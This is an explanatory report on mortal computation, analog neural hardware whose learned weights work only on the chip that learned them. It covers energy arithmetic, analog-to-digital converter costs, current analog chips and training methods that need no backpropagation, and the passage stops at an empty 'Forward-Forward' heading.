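# Mortal computation: AI models bound to the physical hardware that runs them

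## What is mortal computation?

Mortal computation is a way of running an artificial neural network so that what it has learned works only on the physical device it was trained on. If the device fails, that learning is lost. Developers can copy an ordinary AI model to any suitable machine and get the same model again. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named the idea in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), as part of a proposal for hardware that would cost less to make and far less to run. Nobody has yet built a mortal system close to the size of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so much of the case for and against the idea still rests on argument and small experiments.

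### Networks, weights and two kinds of machine

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

The weights $w$ are the adjustable numbers that store what the network has learned. The largest current models have a trillion or more. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs improve. Inference means using the network on new inputs without changing its weights. Users query a model far more often than developers train it, so at scale inference can account for more than 90% of the total energy and cost, according to the survey *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026).

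A machine can store a weight digitally, as a string of bits. Each bit is a voltage that the circuit reads as either 0 or 1, and a voltage slightly too high for a 1 still reads as 1. This removes the small errors caused by imperfect components at every step, so they don't accumulate.

An analog machine represents a number directly by the size of a physical quantity. In the chips most relevant to mortal computation, each weight is a conductance, a measure of how easily a circuit element passes current. A voltage $V$ across an element of conductance $G$ produces a current $GV$, so the circuit multiplies the two values. When many such elements are joined to one wire, their currents add, which gives the whole weighted sum in a single step. Hinton considered this "a lot more sensible" than the digital method, which runs transistors at high power to represent single bits and needs on the order of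 $n^2$ one-bit operations to multiply two $n$-bit numbers.

The drawback is that nothing corrects the errors. A current that is 3% too large makes the number it represents wrong by 3%. *Neural Computation Runs on Dissipative Structures Under Cyclic Calibration* (2026) notes that analog computers have always suffered from signal drift, thermal noise and ageing materials, because their accuracy depends on the physical state of their parts. Manufacturing adds device mismatch, meaning fixed differences between components or whole chips of the same design. These differences are distinctive enough that engineers use them to identify individual chips, a technique that Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* describes.

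In principle, analog machines are no weaker than digital ones. Earlier theoretical work, which Ulmann and colleagues summarise, showed that an idealised analog computer can compute the same functions (on a bounded range of inputs) as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer. Schemes that seem to do more depend on infinite precision, and their advantage disappears once the machine has to tolerate even tiny disturbances. In practice, the two kinds of machine differ in precision, energy use and how easy it is to copy what they hold.

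### Why software is separate from hardware

Computer science relies on separating the work of writing software from the work of designing hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) places the boundary at the instruction set architecture, a specification of every operation that a type of processor can carry out. Programmers and compilers work to that specification. Chip designers can vary the layout, size and speed of a processor as long as each operation does what the specification requires. A program written for one processor will therefore run on another that implements the same specification.

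Hinton writes that separating software from hardware lets people study programs without worrying about electrical engineering, and write a program once and copy it to millions of computers. A trained network can be copied in the same way because its weights are a file. Its owner can keep a backup, start a thousand instances in a data centre, or reload the file years later on machines that did not exist when training ended. Hinton calls such knowledge "immortal" because it outlasts any particular machine, although he adds in a footnote that somebody has to store the file faithfully. A plainer name for an ordinary digital model like this is a copyable model.

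The guarantee requires every processor of a given type to behave identically, operation by operation. This takes a lot of energy and precise fabrication, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's announcement of a lecture Hinton gave in Cambridge.

### Hinton's proposal

Section 8 of the Forward-Forward paper discusses whether learning machines need hardware that is guaranteed to follow instructions faithfully. Engineers built general-purpose computers this way because they assumed that a task could only be done by spelling it out "in excruciating detail", and a machine has to be predictable to carry out a detailed program. A machine that learns has less need to be predictable, since training can find weights that suit the particular hardware it runs on.

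Hinton proposes letting manufacturers accept "large and unknown variations in the connectivity and non-linearities" of devices meant for the same job. Each device would then learn its own weights, exploiting its own peculiarities. Hinton expects this to greatly reduce both the energy used per computation and the cost of making the chips. But the weights are "only useful for that specific hardware instance", so the owner can't copy them to another device and loses them when the hardware fails.

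An invented example shows why copying trained weights directly from one chip to another would go wrong. Suppose a network needs an effective weight of 0.5. On chip A, the component for that weight passes 25% more current than designed, so training settles on a stored value of 0.4, because 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. Nobody has to know about the 25%, because training responds only to the chip's output. If the 0.4 is then copied to chip B, where the matching component passes 20% less current than designed, the effective weight becomes 0.32. Chip B would have needed a stored value of 0.625. One error of this size might not matter, but a large network has billions of weights, each with its own error.

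The example is simpler than Hinton's case because its chips differ only by fixed multipliers, which an engineer could measure and use to convert one chip's weights into another's. Hinton has in mind devices that also differ in their wiring and in the shape of the curve $f$, with no record of how, so there is no simple conversion. How much real chips differ, and how much accuracy a copied network loses, has to be measured. Ulmann and colleagues, who use the term "mortal computation" for today's analog chips, say the model must be trained, "or at least fine-tuned", on the system that will run it. Mortality in this sense can come in degrees, since a network that needs a few minutes of adjustment on a new chip is less mortal than one that has to be trained from scratch.

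Mortal computation needs two things to be practical. The first is a way to train a device without an exact description of it. Backpropagation, the standard training method, requires such a description in its usual form, so Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm as a possible replacement. The second is a way to transfer knowledge between devices without moving weights, which cannot be transferred. For this, Hinton suggested distillation, which trains a new device to imitate the old one's outputs.

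Hinton writes that for anyone who wants to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts, "mortal computation may be the only option". This is a conjecture, and the section containing it reports no energy measurements or experiments on analog hardware. Experiments elsewhere in the paper trained networks with a few million connections, mostly to recognise handwritten digits, and Hinton says it "remains to be seen" how well the training method scales.

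The hardware also needs much more capacity. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Foundation Models* that the largest programmable analog arrays hold about a million parameters, and that the largest chips combining several arrays hold fewer than 100 million. A trillion-parameter network has more than ten thousand times as many parameters as those chips can hold.

Hinton expected ordinary computing to continue alongside mortal computation. The paper says that the Forward-Forward algorithm is unlikely to displace backpropagation "for applications where power is not an issue", and it expects work on very large models to continue with backpropagation. VentureBeat's *At NeurIPS 2022, generative AI and LLMs are hot topics* (2022) reported on his keynote at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year. In it, Hinton said that a mortal computer would be for putting "something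 like GPT-3 in your toaster for one dollar", not for keeping track of bank balances. GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He thought even that use was some years off, and by the Cambridge lecture of May 2023 he had come to think that large digital models were probably the better learners.

### Tuned, unreadable, unchangeable

A model is mortal when its weights are tuned to the quirks of one device. Discussions of mortal computation tend to confuse this property with two others, weights that cannot be read out and weights that cannot be changed, but neither of those makes a model mortal. Wright and colleagues likewise define mortal computation as the situation in which each copy of the hardware needs its own unique parameters.

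An experiment from the 1990s shows that a system can depend heavily on the physics of its chip and still be perfectly readable. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to make a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had to fit in 100 logic cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock and no outside components to help with timing. Thompson evolved the circuit rather than designing it. A program on a desktop computer generated 50 random configurations, loaded each into the real chip, scored its behaviour, and bred the next generation from the better ones. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two outputs.

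Thompson then found that only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's performance. Some of these had no connected path to the output, but fixing their values still made the circuit worse. They must have been acting on their neighbours by some other route, and Thompson suggested the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The full configuration was a string of 1,800 bits that the desktop computer had written to ordinary memory. Anyone could have copied those bits, but they do not record the physical effects that the circuit relied on. The same could be true of a mortal neural network whose stored weights are open to inspection. The claim that a thief cannot read the weights therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that the weights would be useless to the thief.

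Weights can also be unreadable without being mortal. Wright and colleagues propose building a trained network into the fine structure of a material. In a block of glass, for instance, tiny variations in refractive index would encode the parameters, and light passing through would do the computing. The researchers expect reverse engineering of such an object to be "practically impossible at microscopic scales". But the manufacturer would still have the design. If it can make blocks that all behave alike, it can put the same model in a new block, however hard it is to extract the model from an existing one.

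The glass block's weights also can't be changed, which is already true of some simpler devices. The startup Taalas has made a digital chip, the HC1, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B wired in at manufacture. Nobody can retrain the weights in an HC1, but destroying the chip doesn't lose the model, because the digital original is stored elsewhere. A mortal model is nearly the opposite. Its weights have to be changeable, at least while it is learning on its device, and Ulmann and colleagues point out that analog weights may drift in use and so need periodic retraining or recalibration.

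Real designs may be only partly mortal. Wright and colleagues describe their proposed devices as "individual and mortal" because manufacturing variation and later damage would make each one slightly different. They suggest correcting for these differences with a small trainable part, either inside the device or in a digital network attached to it. If the devices vary, each needs its own corrections, and those corrections are mortal in Hinton's sense even though most of the network came from a shared design.

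### Wider and stricter definitions

Other authors use the term differently from Hinton. Ororbia and Friston (2023), in *Mortal Computation*, start from the inseparability of software and hardware but add several requirements. Their mortal computer must have a boundary that separates its inside from its surroundings while letting it sense and act on them (a "Markov blanket" in statistical terms). It must also act to stay within the states it needs to persist, much as an animal needs to keep its temperature within limits. Inference, learning and changes to its own structure must all serve that end, on hardware designed together with the computation.

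By this standard, an analog chip with its own learned weights would qualify only if it also did something to keep itself going. Ororbia and Friston do count clumps of living frog cells, cultures of brain tissue, and W. Ross Ashby's homeostat, an electromechanical device of the 1940s that, when disturbed, switched between internal configurations until its controlled variables were back in range. Mortality is central to their theory of lifelike intelligence, whereas Hinton accepted it as a drawback in exchange for cheap hardware.

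Kleiner defines mortal computation formally, as part of an argument about consciousness. A computation is immortal if it is a combination of reference operations, such as those in a processor's instruction set, and mortal otherwise. The argument assumes computational functionalism, the philosophical view that having a certain experience amounts to carrying out a certain computation. It also assumes that some animal has such an experience although its body cannot run the instruction set of any programming language. If the corresponding computation were a program, the animal would have to perform that program's reference operations, which it cannot do. So the computation is not a program, and because any Turing computation can be written as one, it is not a Turing computation either. It must therefore be mortal. Kleiner takes this as an initial reason to doubt that present AI systems are conscious,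 but leaves open whether a digital machine might somehow realise a mortal computation.

The definition works only if the reference operations are ones that a whole class of hardware shares, a restriction its formal statement leaves out. Without it, any computation could serve as its own reference and nothing would be mortal. The definition also fits Hinton's text only loosely. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the modest reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary Turing computation whose details the programmer does not know. On the radical reading, it is not subject to some of the limits of Turing computation. Kleiner's own premises make every Turing computation immortal, so they allow only the radical reading. Hinton's engineering proposal requires only the modest one, because a chip full of unmeasured defects is hard to copy even if a sufficiently detailed simulation could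 reproduce everything it does.

The rest of this report uses "mortal computation" in Hinton's sense. A network is mortal if its learned weights work only on the device that learned them, whether or not that device acts to preserve itself.

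## How much energy could it save?

Hinton predicted "huge savings" in energy from mortal computation but gave no figure. Part of any saving would come from doing arithmetic with currents instead of bits, and part from keeping the weights where the chip uses them instead of fetching them from a separate memory. Neither requires a mortal model, because a maker can copy the same weights into many precisely made analog chips. Mortality also allows the hardware to be made less precisely, but estimates of how much energy that would save are much harder to find in the literature than estimates for the other two.

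### Multiplying with voltages and currents

A typical analog chip stores one layer of a network in a grid of wires. Horizontal wires carry the inputs as voltages, and vertical wires collect the outputs as currents. A small component joins the two wires at each crossing, and its conductance represents one of the layer's weights. Each component multiplies voltage by conductance (Ohm's law), and each vertical wire adds up the resulting currents (Kirchhoff's current law).

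Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The inputs are 0.2 volts and 0.1 volts. The components on the first vertical wire have conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens (µS), and those on the second have 20 and 5. A supporting circuit holds the vertical wires at zero volts, so that the full input voltage falls across each component. The two output currents, in microamperes (µA), are then:

$$I_1 = (0.2 \times 10) + (0.1 \times 30) = 5\ \mu\text{A}$$

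$$I_2 = (0.2 \times 20) + (0.1 \times 5) = 4.5\ \mu\text{A}$$

All four multiplications and both additions happen together, as soon as the currents settle. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 wires would do a million multiplications in one step. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight two components and subtract one current from the other. Some chips apply the same principle with capacitors, adding charges rather than currents.

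The multiplication itself uses very little energy. A component with conductance $G$ under voltage $V$ dissipates a power of $V^2G$. At 0.2 volts and 10 microsiemens, that is 0.4 microwatts. If the voltage lasts 10 nanoseconds, the component uses 0.004 picojoules (a picojoule, pJ, is a trillionth of a joule). These values are invented for illustration, and a real chip also uses energy to drive the wires and read the result.

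Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes about 64 of the one-bit operations that Hinton objected to, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 256. But in a large model, moving the weights uses more energy than these operations. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running such models, keeps the weights in separate memory chips and must fetch them before multiplying. The analog grid avoids this transfer because its weights stay in place.

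### The few-watts budget

Hinton's remark that a trillion-parameter network running on a few watts may have to be mortal is specific enough to check. Suppose the network uses each of its $10^{12}$ weights once for every token (a word or piece of a word) and produces 10 tokens a second. It then performs $10^{13}$ multiply-adds a second, a multiply-add being one multiplication and the addition that follows it. If "a few watts" means 5:

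$$\frac{5\ \text{joules per second}}{10^{13}\ \text{multiply-adds per second}} = 0.5\ \text{pJ per multiply-add}$$

That half a picojoule has to cover everything, including memory, control circuits and communication between chips.

For current digital hardware, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit operation on Nvidia's H100 GPU and 11.68 pJ for each bit fetched from its high-bandwidth memory. Both values come from hardware measurements and exclude the host computer and cooling. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so it uses 1.04 pJ. *SMART-AIMC* (2026), a study of analog chip design, models an older generation of the same kind of memory at 3.97 pJ per bit. The two memory figures probably differ partly because they include different amounts of the path from memory to multiplier, so the table below gives both as a range.

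| | Energy per weight used | Power at $10^{13}$ a second |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.5 pJ | 5 W |
| 16-bit multiply-add on an H100 | 1.04 pJ | 10 W |
| Fetching a 4-bit weight | 16–47 pJ | 160–470 W |
| Fetching a 16-bit weight | 64–187 pJ | 640–1,870 W |

The arithmetic needs twice the 5-watt budget, though lower precision could bring it within budget. Fetching the weights from memory needs 32 to 370 times the budget. So Hinton was right that a conventional machine can't run this network on 5 watts, but the main reason is memory traffic. Any chip that keeps its weights next to the circuits that multiply by them avoids this traffic. The chip can be digital, and its weights can even be wired in at manufacture.

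The budget also applies only to a network that uses every weight for every token. Many of the largest models now use only a small share of their weights for each token. A network that used one weight in thirty would have 15 pJ for each multiply-add, and the lowest-energy fetch in the table would nearly fit within that. There would still be nothing left for the arithmetic, or for the power the memory draws to hold 500 gigabytes of 4-bit weights. But ordinary improvements in memory might be enough to bring such a network down to a few watts, or close to it.

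### Why data centres have less to gain

All the fetching costs so far are for one user. A data centre can read a weight from memory once and apply it to many users' requests before reading the next, a practice known as batching. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, write the amount of memory a GPU must read for each token as

$$\frac{M_W}{B} + K L$$

where $M_W$ is the size of the weights in bytes, $B$ is the number of tokens the GPU produces together, $L$ is the length of the text so far, and $K$ is the number of bytes the model keeps for each earlier token. All the users in a batch share the first term. The second is private to each user, since everyone's conversation is different.

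At 16 bits each, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. A machine serving one user reads all of it for every token. With 100 users in a batch, they share each read, so each token accounts for only 20 gigabytes. The energy spent fetching weights then drops from 187 pJ per multiply-add to about 1.9 pJ, not far above the energy used by the arithmetic.

Batching brings no comparable saving on an analog grid, because the grid already fetches no weights and normally has to process each user's inputs in a separate step. Compared with the H100 figures, a hypothetical analog chip that used 0.1 pJ per multiply-add in total would use about 1,900 times less energy for a single user, but only about 30 times less for a batch of 100.

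Batching helps less in practice than the formula's first term suggests. *Understanding Efficiency* (2026) measured the language model Llama 3.1 8B and found that energy per output token fell quickly as batches grew, but that most of the gain had come by a batch of four. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which batch size changed energy per token "by several-fold", which is well short of a hundredfold. Part of the reason is the private histories, and part is that a GPU draws power for as long as it runs, whatever it is reading. Niu and colleagues include both in their full model of energy per token:

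$$e = c + \alpha q_W + \beta q_{KV} + P\tau$$

Here $q_W$ and $q_{KV}$ are the shared and private memory traffic, $\tau$ is the time per token, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to each model and machine. The formula was fitted for three language models on two generations of Nvidia GPU, and its predictions for runs left out of the fitting came within 3.73% of the measured averages.

The private histories are also hard to store on analog chips. They grow with every token, so an analog grid would need new conductances written constantly. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, suggests that analog chips may have to handle only the large multiplications and leave the rest to other processors, which would still have to read the histories from memory.

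Large services get enough requests to fill batches. Google reported in May 2026 that its products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to Niu and colleagues, or more than a billion a second. A household robot, or the talking toaster in Hinton's 2022 keynote, has one user and can't share its weights with anyone. The energy case for analog hardware is therefore strongest in small devices, which is also where Hinton placed it.

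### Turning currents back into numbers

Reading a result out of an analog grid often takes a lot of energy, even though the multiplication itself takes little. Between large multiplications, a modern network has to rescale values, apply non-linear functions and compare tokens with one another. Designers usually leave these steps to digital circuits, so the chip must convert each output current into bits with an analog-to-digital converter (ADC), then convert the results back into voltages for the next grid. According to the 2025 survey, frequent conversion can erode the benefit of the whole system.

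*SimSkip* (2026), which proposes a lower-energy converter, models a standard 8-bit conversion as using 1.929 pJ. That is nearly four times the energy budget for a complete multiply-add in Hinton's trillion-parameter network. In the two-by-two example, each conversion would serve only two multiplications and add almost 1 pJ to each, about 240 times the energy of the multiplication itself.

Larger grids use less conversion energy per multiplication, because one conversion reads the sum of a whole vertical wire. With 128 inputs, conversion takes 0.015 pJ per multiplication. But many designs can't store an 8-bit weight in one component or apply an 8-bit input in one step. If a chip splits each weight over four 2-bit components and applies the input one bit at a time, it needs 4 × 8 = 32 conversions instead of one. That raises the conversion energy to 0.48 pJ per multiplication, which is almost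 the whole 0.5 pJ.

Precision makes the problem worse. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) models the energy of a converter as

$$E = (k_1 N + k_2 4^N)V^2$$

where $N$ is the effective number of bits, $V$ is the supply voltage, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants fitted to published converters. At high precision the second term dominates, and each extra bit multiplies the energy by four. The cause is thermal noise, the random jitter of electrons in any warm circuit. One more bit means distinguishing voltages half as far apart, so the noise voltage must halve as well. Noise voltage falls only with the square root of capacitance, which means that the circuit needs four times the capacitance, and charging it takes four times the energy.

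This also limits how much energy a designer can save by lengthening the wires so that more multiplications share each conversion. Doubling the inputs from 128 to 256 spreads each conversion over twice as many multiplications. But it also doubles the range of possible sums, and if the designer adds a bit to keep the same resolution, a noise-limited conversion uses four times as much energy. The conversion energy per multiplication then doubles.

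Conversion accounts for much of the energy used in whole designs. In ISAAC, a well-known accelerator design, the circuits around the grids use roughly half the energy of each tile, and analog-to-digital converters are the largest single item, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). *Time-to-Digital Converter (TDC)-Based Resonant Compute-in-Memory for INT8 CNNs with Layer-Optimized SRAM Mapping* (2026) reports that the converters use 59% of the power in conventional designs.

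Engineers are trying to reduce the energy used by analog-to-digital converters. The SimSkip design skips some of a converter's internal comparisons when it detects that a result is close to an earlier one. Its modelled net saving is 27% of the converter's energy, which isn't enough to remove the bottleneck. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) looks instead for the lowest converter precision that a chip can tolerate, since dropping even one bit can save a lot of energy.

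Hinton expected the Forward-Forward algorithm to eliminate the need for the converters that earlier analog projects had used to calculate training signals digitally. A chip that does digital work between its grids would still need converters to run the trained network. A designer could avoid them by keeping signals analog from one layer to the next, but then nothing would stop errors from building up.

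### What current chips achieve

Chip companies quote efficiency in TOPS per watt, where 1 TOPS is a trillion operations a second. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so the 0.5 pJ budget corresponds to 4 TOPS per watt, and several companies claim far more.

In May 2025 the startup EnCharge AI announced the EN100, an analog chip for laptops and workstations that it says performs more than 200 TOPS at about 8.25 watts. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculates that this is about 24 TOPS per watt, or 0.08 pJ per multiply-add, and compares it with the 150 TOPS per watt that EnCharge's chief executive cites for matrix multiplication alone in published analog chips. The difference roughly indicates how much power goes to memory, data movement and control. EnCharge AI's *EN100* page gives a figure in between, "up to 40 TOPS/W" for the chip's processing cores at 8-bit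 precision. All of these are company claims. As of November 2026 EnCharge had published no benchmarks, price or shipments, and Peddie found no workload behind the company's claim to be up to 20 times more efficient than competitors.

A digital chip has about the same rated efficiency. Moyer's *Axelera Offers 210 TOPS For The Edge* describes the Metis, which does purely digital arithmetic inside its memory and reaches a peak of 210 TOPS at typically less than 10 watts, or at least 21 TOPS per watt. Peak ratings allow only a crude comparison, since they may refer to different precisions and no chip runs at its peak all the time. Still, these two ratings don't show a large advantage for analog arithmetic once the rest of the chip is included.

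The EN100 also has to fetch weights from memory when it runs a large language model. Its 32 gigabytes of memory can deliver at most 68 gigabytes a second, which Peddie calculates would limit a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights to roughly 10 tokens a second. Storing Hinton's trillion-parameter network at 4 bits per weight would take 16 of these chips. Reading from all their memories in parallel, they could produce about two tokens a second. At their rated power they would draw around 130 watts, so they would use 26 times the power budget and run at a fifth of the speed.

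TetraMem, another startup, keeps the weights inside the analog components. Its MLX300 uses resistive memory cells whose conductance the chip can set to many levels. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for 50 to 80 TOPS per watt or better, which is 0.025 to 0.04 pJ per multiply-add at the stated range. This is a target for a chip that had only just reached tape-out in October 2026, when the finished design goes to the factory. TetraMem says the older MLX200 has passed initial tests in silicon.

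The MLX300 needs no outside memory for its weights, but it holds only 64 million of them, at 4 bits each. Storing a trillion weights would take about 15,600 chips. If they shared 5 watts, each chip would have 0.32 milliwatts for its multiplications, converters, built-in digital processor and communication with all the others. A single chip's rating in TOPS per watt doesn't show whether that is possible.

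Independent measurements are rarer and come from much smaller systems. Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*, built a chip with 16 artificial neurons that sorts 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images of arrows into four directions. Its weights are the sizes of tiny capacitors. An ordinary circuit loses some energy each time it charges a capacitor and the rest when it drains the capacitor to ground. This chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the charge to the supply. It also needs no multi-bit converters, because each neuron only has to detect which of two voltages is higher.

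The researchers measured 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy use than they expected from an equivalent capacitor circuit with ordinary charging. Their test covered the supply that drives the weights, but not the separate supplies for the comparators and for the layer that passes signals between the two groups of neurons. The baseline was also analog, so the result doesn't show how the chip's energy use compares with that of a digital chip. The result is good evidence for the charging technique, but the network was about a billion times smaller than the one Hinton described.

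### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

The most dramatic figure comes from Unconventional AI, a startup that wants to compute with oscillators, which are circuits that produce a steady repeating signal. The company's stated goal is to use 1,000 times less power than current systems, according to Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*. The technical source is a June 25, 2026 post on the company's website about an image generator called Un-0.

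Un-0 starts with thousands of oscillators at random points in their cycles. A smaller group, set to a fixed pattern, represents the kind of picture the user wants. The oscillators pull on one another through connections whose strengths are the model's learned weights, until they settle into a pattern. A conventional neural network called a decoder then turns the pattern into pixels.

The company simulated the oscillators on ordinary computers, so there was no oscillator chip whose power use anyone could have measured. The simulation did produce the pictures, and on one standard test of small images their quality is comparable to that of well-known early generators. The company itself says that conventional models are still better.

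*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) projects in more detail that hardware of this type would use 5.9 microjoules and take 57.4 microseconds per image, including a decoder that runs on a separate in-memory chip. That would be far less energy than a GPU uses, but it is a projection for a system nobody has assembled yet. Another prominent claim, in Live Science's *'Thermodynamic computer' can mimic AI neural networks*, also comes from a numerical simulation, which produced images of the digits 0, 1 and 2.

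Even if oscillator chips reached a 1,000-fold saving, this wouldn't show that mortality was responsible. Unconventional AI has put Un-0's weights online for anyone to download, so at present Un-0 is an ordinary copyable model. It would become mortal only if the physical oscillators differed so much that each chip needed its own weights.

### How much of the saving needs mortality?

The arrow-sorting chip shows that analog hardware can save energy without tying a model to one chip. Raghav and colleagues trained one network in software, turned its weights into capacitor sizes and manufactured ten chips from the same design. They ran 4,078 test images ten times on each of five chips. Average accuracy was between 0.84% and 2.18% below the software version, depending on the chip. The chips varied, but not enough to need separate training, at least for such an easy task.

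EnCharge has taken nearly the opposite approach to Hinton's. It uses capacitors whose values depend on their geometry, which standard chip factories can control closely. EnCharge aims to make the analog parts precise enough that a customer can load an existing model, much as on a digital chip. If the EN100 meets its specifications, it will do so with copied weights.

Looser manufacturing tolerances could save some more energy. The mismatch between two components is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of their area, so halving it means making them about four times larger. Larger components hold more charge and take more energy to switch. A network trained to work despite the mismatch could use smaller components, and might also do without some of the circuits that measure and correct errors. Factories could also sell chips that they would otherwise throw away, which would lower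 manufacturing costs but not the energy used to run the chips.

However, learning can only compensate for differences that stay constant, like the fixed errors of chips A and B in the earlier example. Thermal noise changes from moment to moment, so no choice of weights can cancel it. Because this noise is the reason each extra bit of a high-precision conversion takes four times as much energy, mortal computation would leave much of the conversion problem unsolved.

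The EnCharge figures allow a rough guess at the size of the effect. If the EN100's grids reached the 150 TOPS per watt cited for matrix multiplication, they would account for about 16% of the power of a chip that manages 24 overall. Looser manufacturing would save that 16% if it cut the grids' power use to zero. It could save more if it also simplified the converters, and the grids' share would be larger in a chip that stored all its weights in them, because everything else would use less power. But there is no reason in these figures to expect a hundredfold saving from mortality alone. Any saving would also have to outweigh the energy used to train every device separately.

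No published measurement appears to isolate this part of the saving. Doing so would require comparing two versions of a chip, one with large, well-matched components and copied weights, and the other with small, variable components and weights learned on the device. Both would have to do the same task equally well, and the comparison would have to include the whole chip, with its converters.

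## How can a network learn on hardware whose workings are unknown?

A mortal model has to learn on the chip that will run it, and nobody has a full description of that chip. Ordinary training uses an exact description of the network to calculate the gradient, which is how much a small increase in each weight would improve or worsen the output. On unknown hardware, a training method has to measure the gradient, let the hardware's physics produce it, or give each part of the network an objective simple enough to optimize without it.

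### Why backpropagation needs a description

Take a network with two layers of one unit each. The first computes $h = f(w_1x)$ and the second computes $y = w_2h$. If $L$ is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, the slope for the first weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \times w_2 \times f'(w_1x) \times x$$

Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and multiplies it by one factor after another on the way back to $w_1$. Two of those factors, the weight $w_2$ and the steepness $f'$ of the unit's curve, describe hardware between $w_1$ and the output. Both are known exactly in a digital model, but on the chips Hinton imagined, the effective $w_2$ differs from the stored one and nobody has measured the curve. These inaccuracies multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers made the signal 20% too small, only about a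 tenth of the correct signal would reach the first layer. A wiring fault that reversed the sign of a connection would push the weights before it in the wrong direction.

Backpropagation requires what Hinton calls "perfect knowledge" of the forward computation. On small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, a network can still learn surprisingly well when fixed random numbers replace the true weights in the backward pass. Hinton notes that this crude substitute scales poorly to large networks.

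Engineers can also keep backpropagation and let the hardware do part of the computation. In *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021) trained optical, mechanical and electrical systems with a hybrid method, in which the physical system computes the output and a digital model of it computes the backward step. An analog grid can also run in reverse. A circuit drives the error signal into the vertical wires and reads the horizontal ones, which multiplies the signal by the same conductances that the forward pass used, even if their values are unknown. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* that this requires extra circuits for the reversed signals and memory for every layer's outputs. The slope of each unit's response curve must also be obtained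 separately.

### Changing the weights at random

Trial and error needs no description of the hardware. In *Remotely programming the weights of a spintronic neural network* (2026), researchers trained a small network of magnetic devices this way. They tried a new configuration, kept it if the loss on the training examples fell, and otherwise went back to the old one. A computer calculated the loss, but the network ran in hardware. After training, the network distinguished two types of drone with 100% accuracy on the test examples.

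Testing one weight at a time would take a trillion trials to measure a single gradient for a trillion-weight network. It is quicker to change all the weights together, but then their effects mix. Suppose each weight moves by the same small amount $\delta$, in a random direction $s_i$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. If the true slopes are $g_i$, the loss changes by about $\delta\sum_j g_js_j$. Multiplying that change by $s_i/\delta$ gives an estimate of the slope for weight $i$:

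$$\hat{g}_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j s_i s_j$$

The first term is the slope, and the sum is noise from all the other weights. If the $N$ slopes are similar in size, the noise is typically about $\sqrt{N}$ times larger than the slope. That is about 3,000 times larger for ten million weights, and a million times larger for a trillion weights. Averaging over $T$ trials reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, so it takes about $N$ trials to bring the noise down to the size of the slope. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) describes this growth with the number of weights as the fundamental barrier to using such estimates at scale.

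In *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026), researchers trained a language model with 355 million parameters from scratch. Backpropagation brought its loss below 3.0, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, while random perturbation stalled near 8.5, equivalent to about 4,900 tokens. Perturbation is more useful for adjusting an already trained model, because the search can then cover far fewer parameters. Splitting a model into separately trained parts also helps, but in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (2026) backpropagation still reached a lower loss at every budget tested.

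Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* that critics are wrong to judge these algorithms by how long they take to estimate an accurate gradient. That time does grow with the size of the network, but training doesn't need an accurate gradient because many noisy steps can still reduce the error. In the paper's simulations, networks of up to about a million parameters matched the accuracy of backpropagation, and larger networks often reached a given accuracy sooner.

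They also tested a version that perturbs the total input to each unit instead of each weight. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 units has a million weights but only 1,000 units. This advantage disappears in convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights all over an image. The first layer of one test network, for example, had 480 weights and 37,632 unit outputs.

These results show that perturbation can train networks larger than any that an analog chip has yet trained on its own. They are consistent with the failure at 355 million parameters, where the network was hundreds of times larger and the task was much harder. The review *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025) concludes that the noise remains the limiting problem for large networks trained from scratch, even when the method perturbs units.

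### Forward-Forward

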